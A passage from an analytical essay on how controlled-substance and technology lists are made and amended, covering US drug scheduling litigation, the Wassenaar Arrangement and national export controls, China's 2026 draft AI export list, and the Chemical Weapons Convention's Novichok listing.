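In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1991), the D.C. Circuit accepted most of the definition but questioned three of its characteristics: general availability of the drug, recognition in standard medical reference works, and use by a substantial share of doctors. Schedule I exists partly to keep doctors from obtaining a drug easily, so no Schedule I drug could be widely available or widely used. The judges suspected that the reference works posed the same problem, because they might list only drugs that doctors already prescribed. The court asked the DEA to explain how it had used the three characteristics.

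Robert Bonner, who had succeeded Lawn, answered in the Federal Register (1992) with a five-part test. A drug has a currently accepted medical use if:

1. its chemistry is known and reproducible;
2. there are adequate safety studies;
3. adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works;
4. qualified experts accept it;
5. the scientific evidence is widely available.

A drug must pass all five parts of Bonner's test. He took the test from the standards in food and drug law and argued that Congress had followed those standards when it filled the original schedules in 1970. Congress had put accepted medicines, including some without formal FDA approval, in Schedules II to V, and drugs recognised only for research in Schedule I.

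Bonner required at least two valid studies that supported each other as proof that a drug works. He gave no weight to patients' stories or doctors' impressions. His reasons were sound, though limited: patients may respond to a placebo, many were also taking standard medicines, and a drug that causes euphoria can make people feel better without treating their illness. Marijuana failed this test, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 1994, 22 years after NORML filed its petition.

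### How the test can become circular

A drug needs controlled trials to leave Schedule I, but the Schedule I restrictions on research make those trials harder to run. Researchers also need FDA approval for their plans, and Grinspoon told the First Circuit that a listing makes it harder to find volunteers and to persuade university review boards. If these obstacles prevent the trials, the drug stays in Schedule I for lack of evidence, and the obstacles remain.

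The DEA replied that research was difficult but possible. In the MDMA rule, Lawn wrote that researchers "have available avenues" for their work. Bonner told marijuana campaigners to sponsor studies instead of spending their money on lobbying and "perennial litigation". He explained that two of the three disputed characteristics, availability and use by doctors, had played no part in Lawn's decision. The third, about reference works, had rested on the lack of a known, reproducible chemistry.

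In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Admin* (1994), the D.C. Circuit accepted this explanation. It found that none of the five parts was impossible for a Schedule I drug to meet, and the petitioners conceded that the new test had fixed the earlier flaws. The judges also thought it reasonable to prefer rigorous studies to anecdotes, even those from respected doctors.

The court was right that passing the new test was logically possible. Marinol, a capsule of pure THC, became an approved medicine although THC had been in Schedule I. But a company developed Marinol as a standardised product that it could sell. The test is harder to pass in practice for a drug that no company can profit from because, as Kreit notes, the required trials are extremely expensive. Neither court estimated how many trials the controls had prevented.

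Marijuana's chemistry also varies between strains, which more trials would not change. Even if a particular strain works well, marijuana as a whole may never pass the first part of the test, which requires reproducible chemistry. That requirement makes sense for a dose that a pharmacist will dispense, but it is a weaker reason for keeping a whole plant in the strictest schedule.

### What the courts checked and what they left to the DEA

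The courts were strict about authority and procedure but much less willing to judge the science. They asked whether the DEA had received the emergency power, whether its reading of the Act matched what Congress wrote, and whether it had explained its decision.

The clearest example is the finding that MDMA had a high potential for abuse. Lawn relied mainly on MDMA's similarity to listed drugs. In one kind of experiment, rats trained to recognise amphetamine also recognised MDMA. Grinspoon answered that similarity was a poor guide, since WHO's experts had reviewed 17 uncontrolled drugs from the same chemical family and recommended controls on only nine. MDMA also made up only one in ten thousand of the drug exhibits the DEA had compiled between 1972 and 1985.

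The First Circuit judges said they might have preferred Grinspoon's approach if the decision had been theirs. They upheld the finding anyway, because the DEA had "scientifically respectable evidence" and appeals judges lack the expertise to choose between rival studies. They added that the DEA need not wait for widespread harm, since the law refers to a drug's *potential* for abuse. They also held that the agency had no duty to weigh the damage to research, because in their view Congress had already accepted that damage for any drug that met the Schedule I requirements.

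The courts also let the DEA define "accepted medical use" within broad limits. Grinspoon wanted the medical community's opinion to decide whether a drug had such a use, but the First Circuit would not impose that definition on the DEA. The D.C. Circuit likewise treated how much weight to give anecdotes as a policy choice for the agency.

The court also rejected a procedural complaint. The DEA had published its eight characteristics 17 days after the evidence in the marijuana hearing closed, so the petitioners could not tailor their evidence to them. The judges reasoned that the petitioners had then had nearly two years to ask the DEA to reopen the record, but they never did.

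A court that finds an error in an agency's reasoning usually returns the case to the agency, which can make the same decision again with a better explanation, as the DEA did for both drugs. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on agencies' readings of unclear laws, the five-part test has been easier to challenge than the DEA's scientific findings, because the test is an interpretation of three undefined words.

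### Provisional scheduling at the UN

The UN drug treaties had a form of emergency listing, called provisional scheduling, before the United States did. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs can make it mandatory under the 1961 treaty. Under the 1971 treaty, each government decides whether to apply provisional controls, and the Commission can only encourage it to do so.

Governments have rarely used these powers. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014) describes two cases. In 1981 the Commission considered mandatory controls on pentazocine, an opioid painkiller, but decided against them and listed the drug through the normal process in 1984. In 2014 the United Kingdom proposed provisional controls on mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant, under the 1971 treaty. British delegates said reported use in the UK had fallen by two-thirds after a national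 ban. Hallam and colleagues object that the ban may not have caused the fall, because young people's drug use was changing quickly anyway.

They object mainly that provisional scheduling lets a government restrict a drug before WHO's experts have assessed its dangers or medical uses. Alarm about new drugs makes a mistake more likely. The objection applies to any emergency listing, but it is stronger when the review may be slow. Hallam and colleagues report that a lack of money once forced WHO's expert committee to postpone its regular meetings for six years. A provisional control that stayed in force until the committee reported could have lasted longer than any emergency listing under US law.

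The European Commission proposed a milder form of temporary control for new drugs. Officials could take a substance off the market for a year while experts assessed it, and only the most harmful drugs would carry criminal penalties. A mistaken ban would therefore do less damage than a mistaken listing in Schedule I.

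## 1996 to 2026: export-control lists, from consensus to separate national lists

An export-control list works best when other supplier countries have similar rules, because a buyer turned away by one country can try another. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their lists through a committee called CoCom, where any member could veto another's sale to the Soviet bloc.

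CoCom closed in 1994. Governments founded its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, with a declaration in The Hague on 19 December 1995, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The Arrangement began work in 1996, with Russia among the founders, and now has 42 members. Each member decides for itself which licences to grant, so one can approve a sale that another has refused.

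### The yearly cycle

1. Proposal. A government drafts a new entry, or a change to an old one, and sends it to the other members.
2. Expert group. Technical and licensing officials from the member states negotiate the wording in Vienna, over several sessions a year.
3. Plenary. The members meet once a year, normally in December, and adopt changes by consensus.
4. National law. Each government writes the changes into its own rules. Until it does, they have no legal force there.

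The last step can be slow. In December 2002 the members raised the performance level at which they controlled computers, but the US Commerce Department did not put the change into its regulations until 10 December 2003, according to a notice archived with the White House (2006) announcement of a later change. A proposal that fails in December must also wait for the next plenary. Adding an item to the list can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

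Consensus among 42 members is hard to reach even when none of them is hostile. If each government had a 98% chance of accepting a proposal and decided independently, the chance that all 42 would accept is 0.98⁴², or about 43%. Under the two-thirds rule of the 1971 drug treaty, the same proposal would almost certainly pass. These are only rough estimates, because real governments influence one another and negotiators rewrite proposals to win over doubters.

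The experts in Vienna represent their governments, so Wassenaar has no equivalent of WHO's drug committee, which gives its own opinion before the politicians vote. The members keep their negotiations confidential. A company that wants to contest an entry has to persuade its own government to raise it.

### Criteria for dual-use items

A dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. The members publish their criteria for choosing such items alongside the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*. An item should be a major or key element in a country's ability to develop, produce, use or improve military capabilities of its own. Members should also consider:

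- whether buyers can get it from outside the member states;
- whether governments can control its export effectively;
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively;
- whether another export-control regime already covers it.

The main criterion concerns how dangerous an item is, and most of the others concern whether a control would work. A very dangerous item may therefore stay off the list because a non-member sells it freely. This fits the decision rule in the first section, where a control that prevents little harm is harder to justify. However, the criteria do not set a standard of evidence. Nobody has to show how likely a foreign army is to use the item, or publish an estimate of what the control will achieve.

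*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) identifies three assumptions behind cooperation on export controls, which are that governments know whom to target, can control the movement of technology across borders, and can define the items to be controlled. The US had trouble controlling the movement of computers, and governments had trouble defining hacking tools.

### The performance limit for computers

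Weapons designers and codebreakers need fast computers, and so do weather forecasters and banks. The United States used speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide which computers needed an export licence. The specification was clear to exporters because they could calculate the figure for any machine.

From January 1996 the limit depended on the destination and the buyer. The strictest limits short of a near-total ban applied to about fifty countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia. For those countries, the limits changed as follows:

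| Date | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Presidents left the limits unchanged for three and a half years, then raised them five times in thirty months. By 2002 the limit was 27 times its 1996 level for civilian buyers and 95 times its 1996 level for military buyers.

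The main reason was that ordinary computers kept getting faster. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough to fall under export controls. If the speed of ordinary business computers doubles every 18 months, a limit set at twice their current speed will start to cover them after 18 months, and a limit set at four times their speed will do so after three years. If governments need a year to turn an agreed limit into law, the lower limit will be in force for only six months before it covers ordinary computers. The higher limit lasts longer, but it immediately exempts many more of the machines that worried officials.

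Buyers could also link many slower computers into a cluster. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, count a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. In 2000 GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines and did not account for clusters. MTOPS was also a poor guide to a machine's usefulness because it measured theoretical speed, which could differ from speed on a particular task.

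### Weak evidence for each new limit

The 1996 limits on computer exports relied heavily on a 1995 Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, which argued that computers below certain speeds were becoming too widely available to control. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 review of that decision, found that the study had little empirical evidence for this conclusion and did not assess how countries of concern might use these computers militarily.

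Congress responded to such worries with a law in November 1997 that required the president to justify each new limit. The president had to report on whether other countries supplied such computers, what military uses the newly freed machines could have, and how those uses would affect US security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the president's report on raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS did not adequately justify the increase. The president's report concentrated on availability and did not address how the change would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build themselves.

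GAO was right that availability and danger are different questions. A computer of 100,000 MTOPS was as useful for designing a weapon in 2002 as in 2001, when it still needed a licence. But if a buyer could easily get the same computing power elsewhere, the licence no longer protected anyone. In that case officials had a good reason to raise the limit, though they were still obliged to give Congress evidence that the machines were easy to get.

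In February 2006 the president replaced the formula itself (GAO 2006). The new measure, adjusted peak performance, is a weighted sum of the speeds of a computer's processors. Vector processors, typical of specialised supercomputers, have a weight of 0.9, and other processors 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, a teraflop being a trillion calculations a second. A machine built from ordinary processors could therefore reach 2.5 teraflops before it needed a licence (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75), while a vector machine could reach only about 0.83.

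The weights kept controls tighter on machines that were harder to get elsewhere, but the limit was still a fixed number, and governments have had to raise it repeatedly. In January 2025, US officials again chose a fixed number, this time for AI, when the AI Diffusion Rule set a limit based on the computation used to train a model.

### Intrusion software

In the early 2010s, researchers found that repressive governments were using commercial spyware against journalists and dissidents. Two of the best-known suppliers were Gamma, which sold FinFisher, and the Italian company Hacking Team. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control exports of such tools.

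They wrote a class listing based on what the software did. Under their definition, intrusion software is designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also do at least one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or change data on it;
- change the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The definition excluded some ordinary tools, such as debuggers, which programmers use to find faults, and software for tracking lost devices.

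The members controlled the products that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software. They also controlled the "technology" for developing it, which in export law means the information needed to make something. They did not control intrusion software itself, partly because a traveller with an infected laptop would then have become an exporter.

That last control caused most of the problems. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw, to prove that the flaw is real, then sends the exploit and an explanation to the company that can fix the program. An attacker needs much the same information. The definition described the techniques well enough, but defenders also used them.

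In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. The department would generally have refused licences for tools that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. It received almost 300 comments. Security researchers objected that they would need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office, because US law can treat that conversation as an export. Large companies would have needed licences to share information among their own staff. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

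The department had a reasonable aim, and the Wassenaar text had some effect on the companies that had prompted it. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export authorisation in 2016, so the company needed separate permission for sales outside the EU. But the US draft would have slowed the people who repair software, and attackers already breaking the law had little reason to apply for a licence.

The Commerce Department did not finish the rule, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In 2016 the members could not agree on the main changes. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to report and fix flaws or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the control on software that operates intrusion software, so that it covered only "command and control". The Commerce Department's revised rule was published in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022, more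 than eight years after the original decision.

The consensus rule made the mistake hard to correct, because every other member had to agree to the change. But the members missed it in the first place because they negotiated in private. Outside experts found the main problem within weeks of seeing the US draft, and they could have found it in 2013 if the members had published the text before adopting it.

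### The 2018 law on emerging technologies

By 2018 many members of Congress thought that the existing lists missed new technologies until China had already acquired them. The Export Control Reform Act of that year told the government to look for "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and not yet controlled. Congress did not define either kind of technology. It did prescribe a process:

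1. Officials from several departments identify candidates, using public and classified information.
2. They consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread.
3. The public has a chance to comment.
4. The Commerce Department sets the controls. At a minimum, it must require a licence for countries under a US embargo. Arms embargoes count, so this includes China.
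5. The State Department proposes the technology to the relevant international regime within the following year. If the regime has not listed it after three years, officials may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control.

The law therefore allows the United States to act first and seek agreement afterwards. It also requires officials to consider how a control might harm American research, a factor the drug laws do not mention. Exporters who lose foreign customers may have less money to develop the next generation of the technology.

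Officials found the process hard to apply. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology, including AI. In May 2022 it said it would stop sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" because doing so had delayed some controls. Wassenaar or another regime had already agreed to control many of the technologies the department listed in those first years.

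### The 0Y521 holding category

Since 2012 the Commerce Department has had a quicker option, which is to put an unlisted item in a temporary category known as 0Y521. The Defense and State Departments must agree that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify the control. The listing lasts one year. The Commerce Department can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the item to an international regime. A senior Commerce official must find that any extension beyond three years serves national security or foreign policy.

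In January 2020 the department used 0Y521 for a type of AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images. The entry covered software that lets a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, and then trains a neural network to find that object in other images. It applied only if the software also adjusted the images for differences in scale, colour and rotation. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The control took effect at once, and the public could comment afterwards. The department extended it a year later.

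A 0Y521 listing, like the DEA's emergency listing of a drug, has a time limit. The DEA extends a temporary listing when its own permanent process is under way, but the government can extend a 0Y521 listing only if it has asked other countries to adopt the control. Officials must therefore explain the danger to foreign experts, who may have no interest in protecting an American advantage.

The department can act even faster with an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. The letter requires no public comment, and competitors may not know it exists.

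### Russia's veto and the national lists

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it blocked many proposed additions to the Wassenaar lists. The other members cannot remove Russia because the group has no expulsion procedure, and creating one would need Russia's consent. According to CSIS, Russia stays in the group partly to ensure that the controls are not aimed at it and to veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests.

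Some of this fits the definition of political capture, since a member's own economic interests are not among the criteria for choosing items. But the members also committed in the founding documents not to direct the Arrangement against any state, so Russia has a basis for objecting to a control designed with Russia in mind. Outsiders cannot judge individual cases, because the members do not publish rejected proposals or the reasons for rejecting them. The blockage is only partial, since the members agreed on some changes to the lists at their 2025 plenary.

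Other governments began to list technologies on their own. France controlled quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February 2024. The United Kingdom followed in March, Canada in June, and Italy and Spain over the summer. On 6 September the United States added controls on quantum computing, chipmaking equipment and 3D printing, among other things. It also let exporters ship the newly controlled items without a licence to countries with equivalent rules. CSIS counted 11 eligible countries and 24 technologies, although not every country qualified for every technology.

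The governments had clearly coordinated, since several of their lists set the same threshold for quantum computers. These lists control machines with at least 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and machines with more qubits are controlled even at higher error rates. An exporter can easily check a machine against this definition. But the governments did not publicly explain why they chose 34, so independent physicists could not assess whether the number was sensible.

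These separate lists created a loophole inside the European Union, where goods move freely between countries. If one country controlled an item and another did not, a company in the second could receive the item from the first and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, called for a single set of EU controls to close such loopholes.

On 8 September 2025 the Commission updated the common EU list, adding quantum computers and their cooling equipment, tools for making and testing semiconductors, advanced computing chips, and some 3D printers. The change took effect on 15 November. Earlier updates had followed what the international regimes formally adopted. This one also included controls that EU countries had accepted in those negotiations but that the regimes could not adopt because a member objected. In effect, a Russian veto in the regimes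 no longer kept a control off the EU list. The update also restored a single list for the EU's 27 members, about 21 months after France had acted alone.

### Speed against uniformity

A small coalition of countries can act sooner than a consensus body, but it controls less of the world's supply. Suppose a consensus listing takes three years and covers 90% of supply, while a coalition listing takes six months and covers 60%. If the technology matters for five years, the consensus listing gives two years of control at 90%, equal to 1.8 years of full control, and the coalition listing gives 4.5 years at 60%, equal to 2.7. If the technology matters for ten years, the figures are 6.3 for consensus and 5.7 for the coalition, and they are equal at eight years.

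This calculation favours the coalition for fast-moving technologies such as chips. However, it is correct only if covering 60% of supply prevents 60% of the harm. If the remaining suppliers can make more, buyers will switch to them, and the control may do almost nothing except transfer sales. Where one company dominates, a single country's controls can be enough. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the effect of Dutch controls is far out of proportion to the country's share of world trade.

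Companies also have to check the same product against several lists with different wording and dates. CSIS cites the American Chamber of Commerce in the EU, which says smaller companies find this hard. The main Finnish employers' association blames the growth of uncoordinated national decisions on the difficulty of adding items at Wassenaar.

The consensus rule also provides some protection against misuse, because a government that wants to hurt a commercial rival has to get the agreement of states that trade with that rival. A coalition of allies has less of this protection. CSIS reports that European governments worry about joining controls that explicitly target China. Countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, such as Singapore and Taiwan, have copied its lists but may be less willing to copy lists that look like the policy of one bloc.

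On balance, the national lists were justified for the technologies they covered, since Russia might never have agreed to control them. The EU's approach is better than 27 separate decisions because it is nearly as fast and restores a common text. Its weakness is that neither the blocked proposals nor the evidence for them is public, so outsiders cannot check whether the new entries meet the old criteria.

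### China's draft list of AI technologies

China is not a member of Wassenaar and keeps its own catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 entries, according to the announcement reproduced by the state news agency Xinhua in *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). Twenty-three concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), 12 concern solar power and five concern biotechnology.

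The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26. The prohibited technologies include AI that generates and alters malicious code, according to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. They also include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would restrict exports of AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities. Defenders need such tools as much as attackers do, so China may face the same objections the Wassenaar members faced over intrusion software.

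Whether a company needs a licence for a restricted model would depend on whether the technology itself leaves China. The commerce ministry's explanation, as Xie and Huang report it, distinguishes several cases:

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered |
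| On the company's own cloud abroad, if the risk is fairly controllable | Automatic licence |
| Through an open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Through other installations on computers abroad | Licence required |

Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. Automatic licences would also cover Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

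The exemptions make the draft much milder than companies might have feared. In July, Chinese authorities had talked with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the draft, foreigners could keep using those models online.

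The exemptions also fit poorly with one of the ministry's stated reasons, stopping the spread of dangerous technology. A company can cut off someone who misuses its model through a website, but it cannot recall a model's parameters once it has released them. The draft nevertheless offers automatic licences for such releases. The outright bans are easier to explain as safety measures. Much of the remaining list looks like an attempt to track valuable technology and keep some of it at home, and the solar entries support this reading. One of them covers the engineering of polysilicon production lines with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year, which poses no obvious danger to the public.

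The ministry's delisting policy supports the same conclusion. The ministry promises to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). An outdated technology has less commercial value but may still be harmful. The ministry also reports that research institutes and industry bodies assessed the entries in depth and that it consulted the main companies.

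A temporary measure took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final list is in force, exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user, or let it pass into foreign ownership or control. They must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way.

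Registration of this kind is a light form of emergency listing. Officials learn who is exporting what before they settle the final controls, and a mistake means some paperwork for a company instead of a lost sale. The process can be quick. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television as reporting that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers, had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad.

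The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. In early December 2026 the list was still a draft, and the registration requirement remained in force.

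## 1997 to 2020: the chemical weapons schedules and the Novichok amendment

Unlisted items mostly escape drug and export controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem with a general definition that bans every chemical weapon. Its three schedules determine only what the 193 member states must declare and open to inspectors. The schedules took effect with the Convention in 1997 and did not change until 2020, two years after an unlisted nerve agent killed a woman in England.

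### The general-purpose criterion

The general definition is called the general-purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that suit that purpose. The treaty text published by the OPCW, which runs the inspections, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A farm supplier can therefore legally store a tonne of poisonous pesticide, but loading it into artillery shells would make it an illegal chemical weapon.

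The definition also covers natural poisons. Schedule 1 names only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had used another toxin, epibatidine, to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison two years earlier. The Convention covered epibatidine without any amendment to the schedules. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (March 2026), the British ambassador Rampling noted that the OPCW's Director-General had confirmed that the Convention covers it.

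The definition is weak because it depends on intent. An inspector can test what a chemical is but not what its owner plans to do with it, and a laboratory can make small amounts of an unlisted chemical without telling the OPCW. The schedules partly fill this gap by requiring states to report certain chemicals whatever their purpose. The treaty's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

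Leaving a dangerous chemical off the list is less serious than a similar omission under the drug laws, because a state that turns an unlisted chemical into a weapon still breaks the treaty. However, inspectors are less likely to find out than if the chemical were listed.

### How the guidelines trade danger against commerce

The Annex gives guidelines for each schedule:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
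|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the Convention | High | Significant | Some |
| History as a weapon | Counts towards listing | Not mentioned | Counts towards listing |
| Toxicity and other properties | Would enable use as a weapon | Could enable it | Might enable it |
| Role as an ingredient | Used in the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical | Used in the final reactions for, or important in making, a chemical in Schedule 1 or part A of Schedule 2 | Important in making a chemical in Schedule 1 or part B of Schedule 2 |
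| Legitimate use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |

From Schedule 1 to Schedule 3, the link to weapons weakens from "would" to "could" to "might", while commercial use grows. A chemical that armies have used as a weapon could fit Schedule 1 or Schedule 3, and the main difference is how much industry needs it. Phosgene, a choking agent used in the First World War, is in Schedule 3, and manufacturers use it in bulk to make plastics. Applying the strictest controls to every such factory would be expensive. WHO's 1970 guide for drug schedules similarly weighs danger against medical usefulness.

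The guidelines only list factors for governments to take into account. Like the eight factors in US drug law, they have no weights and set no standard of proof.

A Schedule 1 listing brings the heaviest duties. A state that wants to make such a chemical at a new facility must describe the site to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins and accept an initial inspection. It must also report each year on the facility's past and planned activities. The main exception is for laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes (Costanzi and Koblentz, *Updating the CWC*, 2020).

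### Changing a schedule under Article XV

An ordinary amendment to the Convention fails if a single state votes against it, and the states that vote for it must then ratify it. *Article XV* provides a simpler route for technical changes, including all changes to the schedules:

1. Proposal. A member state sends its text and supporting information to the Director-General, who circulates them.
2. Evaluation. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General assesses its consequences and informs every member.
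3. Recommendation. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, on which 41 states sit, recommends adoption or rejection.
4. Objection. Members have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
5. Conference. If a member objects, the Conference of all member states decides at its next session.
6. Entry into force. The change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period.

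An unopposed change can therefore take effect in about a year (90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days). A government that does not respond is counted as consenting, which helps a proposal that most governments accept but few care about.

If even one state objects, the proposal goes to the Conference, which tries to reach consensus. If that fails, Article VIII of the Convention allows a decision by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A single state can therefore delay a listing but, unlike a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot veto it.

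Article XV has no emergency procedure for listing a chemical, so even an agent that has just killed someone must go through the full process. Removing a chemical from the schedules follows the same steps.

### Why the agents stayed unlisted

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed starting in the 1970s. They block an enzyme that the nervous system needs. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the schedules. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, the governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon.

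The US government kept the agents classified as top secret for years. In Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, Koblentz also describes a worry that listing the agents would open a "Pandora's box" by forcing governments to regulate their ingredients. That could burden the chemical industry and give enemies clues about how to make the agents.

A chemical weapons schedule has to describe a chemical precisely enough for governments to know whether they have it, but a weapons maker can use the same description to learn what to look for. Drug schedules seldom have this problem, because a drug is usually already on sale when officials list it.

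The case for silence was strongest in 1993, when the Convention opened for signature and the structures were still secret. It weakened after Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published structures in a memoir, *State Secrets* (2008). But other publications gave different structures, and outsiders could not tell which were right. A government with secret knowledge would have helped to show which were right if it had proposed a listing.

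Secrecy also left the OPCW's scientists poorly informed. Kelle (2022), who worked at the OPCW during most of these events, recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that its Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011 but had no information to confirm the published claims. In 2018 the open literature still contained no verifiable data on the agents' toxicity, or on how to detect them, protect against them or treat their victims. Doctors and emergency crews, as well as weapons makers, would have wanted some of this information.

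A class listing reduces the problem because it can cover an agent without singling it out. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands eventually proposed listing two broad families, with example molecules that had never appeared in the open literature on Novichoks. Whatever the reason for choosing them, these examples did not show readers which members of the families were most dangerous.

### From Salisbury to the schedules

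| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and Skripal's daughter fall ill from a nerve agent in Salisbury |
| 12 April 2018 | The OPCW confirms Britain's identification of the chemical, which is on no schedule |
| 30 June 2018 | Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley fall ill in nearby Amesbury from a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent; Sturgess later dies |
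| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families to Schedule 1 |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups of chemicals |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects Russia's package |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second |
| 24 September 2019 | Russia submits a new version without its fifth group |
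| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

Britain accused Russia of the Salisbury attack within days, and Russia denied it. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death.

The process took 27 months from the attack to entry into force, and no government made a formal proposal in the first seven. At a Council meeting on 4 April 2018, Guatemala had already asked whether the attack might lead to a change under Article XV. Two weeks later, Russia itself recommended that the Director-General draft changes to the schedules. But the Director-General cannot start the procedure, and Kelle writes that the governments calling for action did not fully understand that one of them had to make a formal request.

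Meanwhile, the Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board to review new nerve agents and invited governments to share what they knew. Only Russia publicly acknowledged responding. It sent scientific papers and patents that had been cited in claims that Western countries might have invented Novichoks. The Board advised considering whether to change the schedules.

The Council kept to its deadlines and acted on the joint proposal exactly 90 days after the sponsors submitted it. Russia dissociated itself from that decision but did not block consensus, then objected five days before the 90-day period for objections ended. Without the objection, the change could have taken effect around October 2019, roughly eight months earlier than it did.

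The Director-General announced the approval on 10 December 2019, setting 7 June 2020 as the start date for all members, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Governments still had to check whether their own laws covered the new entries. Canada had sponsored the change, but Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the date it came into force there.

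### The rival proposals

Russia's first two groups were much narrower versions of the families in the joint proposal. Each molecule in those families has four positions where a chain of carbon atoms can vary. Leaving aside ring-shaped chains, Kelle counts 880 options at each of two positions and 386,760 combinations for the other two. That makes 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 300 billion, possible molecules, of which Russia's versions covered seven.

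Russia objected that the broad families might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity. It was probably right, and public evidence on toxicity was thin even for the better-known agents. Costanzi and Koblentz note that computer studies disagreed with the high toxicity Mirzayanov had reported. But close structural similarity to a listed chemical is a reason for listing under the Schedule 1 guidelines, so governments did not need to test every molecule.

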